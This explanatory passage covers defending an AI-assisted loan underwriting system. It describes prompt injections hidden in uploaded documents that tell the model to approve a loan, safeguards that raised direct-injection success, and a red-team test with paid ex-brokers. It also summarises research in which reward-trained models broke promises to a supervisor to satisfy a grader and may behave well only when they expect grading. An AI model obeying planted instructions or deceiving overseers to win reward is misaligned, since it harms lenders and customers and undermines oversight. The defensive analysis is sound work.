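A document can also contain text addressed to the model, such as an instruction to approve the loan. This is called prompt injection. Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber (2026) point out in *PIBench* that a loan application may combine form data, a bank statement, free-text notes and data from other companies. Any part an outsider can write in could contain an instruction. The text may be white on white, tiny or off the edge of the page, so that software reads it without people seeing it.

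The best models now resist simple hidden instructions. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded papers containing such instructions. The instructions had negligible effects on most of the leading models, but Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to long ones near the beginning or middle of longer papers, and older, smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible. The weakness is likely to carry over to loan underwriting, although the task is different, and lenders may be tempted to use small models because they are cheap.

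A lender should look for hidden text before it converts a PDF to plain text, because the conversion discards the color, size and position of the words. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built a detector that uses both the file's structure and its text. It correctly classified 95.9% of a test set in which half of the files contained hidden instructions and half were similar but harmless. They caution that this result doesn't show the detector would work as well on real-world documents.

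Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents contain hidden instructions, and the detector has the same error rate on documents with and without them. It would catch about 96 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 406 others. Ordinary documents may cause fewer mistakes than the deliberately similar ones in the test. Still, a lender should respond to an alarm by getting a clean copy from the source rather than accusing the broker, who may never have seen the hidden text.

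Adding safeguards can make some attacks more successful. *FinHarness* (2026) tested a layered safety system for AI agents in finance. The system cut the success rate of emotional manipulation by 43.8 percentage points and of fabricated documents by 25 points, but raised that of direct injections by 16.7 points. A lender that looked only at the overall result could miss this increase, so it should test each type of attack separately.

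### Whose instructions count

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how the companies want their models to behave, give broadly similar rankings of whose instructions a model should follow. The developer's rules come first, followed by instructions from the operator (the business that builds a product on the model) and then from the user. Instructions inside a document or a search result have no authority of their own, and the model should treat them as information.

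In a lender's system, the lender is the operator and the broker is usually a user. The ranking of operators and users determines only whose instructions the model follows, not whose factual claims it should believe.

| Source of the text | Can it tell the system what to do? | Can it establish a fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's instructions | Yes | No |
| Broker's messages | Only for choices such as the loan amount | No |
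| Uploaded documents | No | Not until the source confirms them |
| Data direct from a bank, employer or tax office | No | Yes, unless someone shows it is wrong |

An aggregator that builds its own assistant for brokers is the operator of that assistant, and can instruct it to present every client as favorably as possible. So the lender's system should treat whatever the assistant sends as a message from a broker, however official it looks.

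Developers can also only train models to follow a ranking, not guarantee that they will. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, every customer note was labeled as unverified, but most of the models still sometimes relied on the notes. The lender needs a system that limits the damage when the model makes this mistake.

### Building the system around the van loan

Suppose the broker uploads a payslip showing an income of 3,200, when the customer really earns 2,900.

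A language model extracts facts from the payslip into fixed fields, such as the employer's name and the monthly income, and notes where on the page it found each one. It can't see the score, approve a loan or send a message, so a hidden instruction to approve can at worst produce a wrong entry. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), a study of résumé screening, recommends a similar separation between instructions and applicants' data, and keeping the original document alongside the cleaned-up text so that an auditor can compare them.

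The lender's software requests the applicant's income directly from the bank or employer and receives the true figure, 2,900. This defeats a forged payslip, however convincing it is. The lender must find the employer's contact details itself, because a forger can put a friend's phone number on the letterhead.

**The decision should follow a fixed rule.** Ordinary code calculates the score from the confirmed figures and compares it with 600, so the same facts always produce the same result, whatever the wording.

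Research on insurance claims gives another reason to limit the model's role. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on 3,780 claims, each requiring about 23 judgments about the rules. The best accuracy on a single judgment was 95.5%, but no model got every judgment right in more than 36.9% of cases. Independent mistakes would produce roughly the same result, since 0.955²³ is about 35%. The models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, compared with 97% for human experts on a sample.

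The models also made errors when a fact changed. Each claim required three intermediate conclusions, such as whether the policy covered the loss. When a new fact should have reversed one of these, models that had got the original right failed to update it 29% to 40% of the time. Brokers often correct an entry after the first decision, and a model may then keep its old conclusion, whereas code recalculates the score.

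Results vary widely between models too. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), 13 models completed between 30% and 88% of 300 underwriting tasks correctly. In one task, two small models recommended products that weren't in the insurer's guidelines 58% to 66% of the time.

**The system should treat what the broker writes as a claim.** If the broker replies that the customer has just had a raise, the system records the claim and asks the employer to confirm it. As with any changed entry, the lender rescores the application only once it has the evidence. This prevents the mistake over the missing receipt. The assistant should avoid promising to reconsider, given what such a promise did in the experiment. It could write, "We will ask the employer to confirm the new salary."

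The submission log should also record every message, document and extracted figure, along with the version of the model that read it. Grouping these records by broker shows when a broker's software has spread its trials across many clients so that no single file looks unusual. The limit on each broker's unsupported changes also matters more when software makes them, because it can keep trying long after a person would stop.

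The log also lets the lender search for similar documents. If five of a broker's clients have employment letters with the same unusual sentence, someone should call the employers. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a template that all five employers found online.

When an applicant's records conflict, a member of staff should find out why. For example, a payslip may show 3,200 and the bank record 2,900 because the customer has a second account or the bank's figure leaves out a bonus. A model might accept a plausible excuse from the broker, and a rigid rule might refuse an honest customer. The reviewer should look at both records before reading any summary by the model, which may have repeated the broker's explanation.

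If 8% of 15,000 applications a year contain a conflict and each takes 20 minutes to resolve, the lender needs 400 hours of staff time a year, about a quarter of one full-time job. That seems manageable, but the hours could easily double if the lender allows only small differences when matching incomes. The lender should start by flagging differences large enough to change the decision.

**A lender can test the system by paying people for approvals.** It could hire ten former brokers, give each 30 invented customers who shouldn't qualify, and pay 300 for every loan they get approved. The brokers would work on a copy of the system, with invented bank and employer records, and could use any AI tools they liked. This could reveal weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks would miss. The test should also include some eligible customers, because otherwise a system that refuses everyone would get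 a perfect result.

If none of the 300 ineligible customers gets through, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. Smaller tests leave more uncertainty. GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of 108 false claims that followed a refusal, but a failure rate as high as 2.7% would still be consistent with that result. For a lender that refuses 4,000 applications a year, that rate would mean 108 bad approvals if a false claim followed every refusal. The lender should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the developer updates it.

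### AI agents rewarded for approvals

A brokerage may give the whole job to an AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of actions on its own. The agent would collect the customer's details, submit applications and answer the lender's questions. The agent earns no commission, but the brokerage does, so the brokerage may keep whichever version of the agent gets the most loans approved, or train the agent directly by rewarding it for each approval.

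Research on a different task suggests what this could lead to. In reinforcement learning, a "grader" scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models trained this way try to do what their developers intend or what they believe the grader rewards. Both aims usually lead to the same behavior, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

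To separate the two, they took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from an early and a late stage of a training run that included no safety training. They trained some copies further on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others on documents in which the reverse is true. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

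| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. In some cases it broke the promise even after noting the conflict in its written reasoning.

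Højmark and colleagues did not test whether an agent rewarded for approvals would misstate a customer's income, so the claim that it would is an inference. Their models wrote code and had no safety training, unlike the models that companies release. But the situations are similar because an approval completes the broker's task, and reporting the customer's true income sometimes prevents approval. Højmark and colleagues also warn that standard safety training may not remove the problem, because a model that pursues only a high score can behave well whenever it predicts that it will be graded.

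The same inference applies to the lender's own assistant. If the lender rewards it for completed applications or satisfied brokers, it may learn to accept weak answers. The lender should instead score it on whether the figures it collected match outside records, including figures it had no reason to expect anyone to check. The 9% result gives some hope that this would help, since the late version mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

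An AI agent has no license or income to lose, so penalties have to fall on the brokerage that uses it. Several brokerages may also rent the same agent. If 40 of the hypothetical lender's 100 brokers use an agent that leaves out small debts, all 40 will start to look suspicious at about the same time. The lender should record which agent and version prepared each application, or it may accuse 40 brokers of lying because of a fault in one piece of software.
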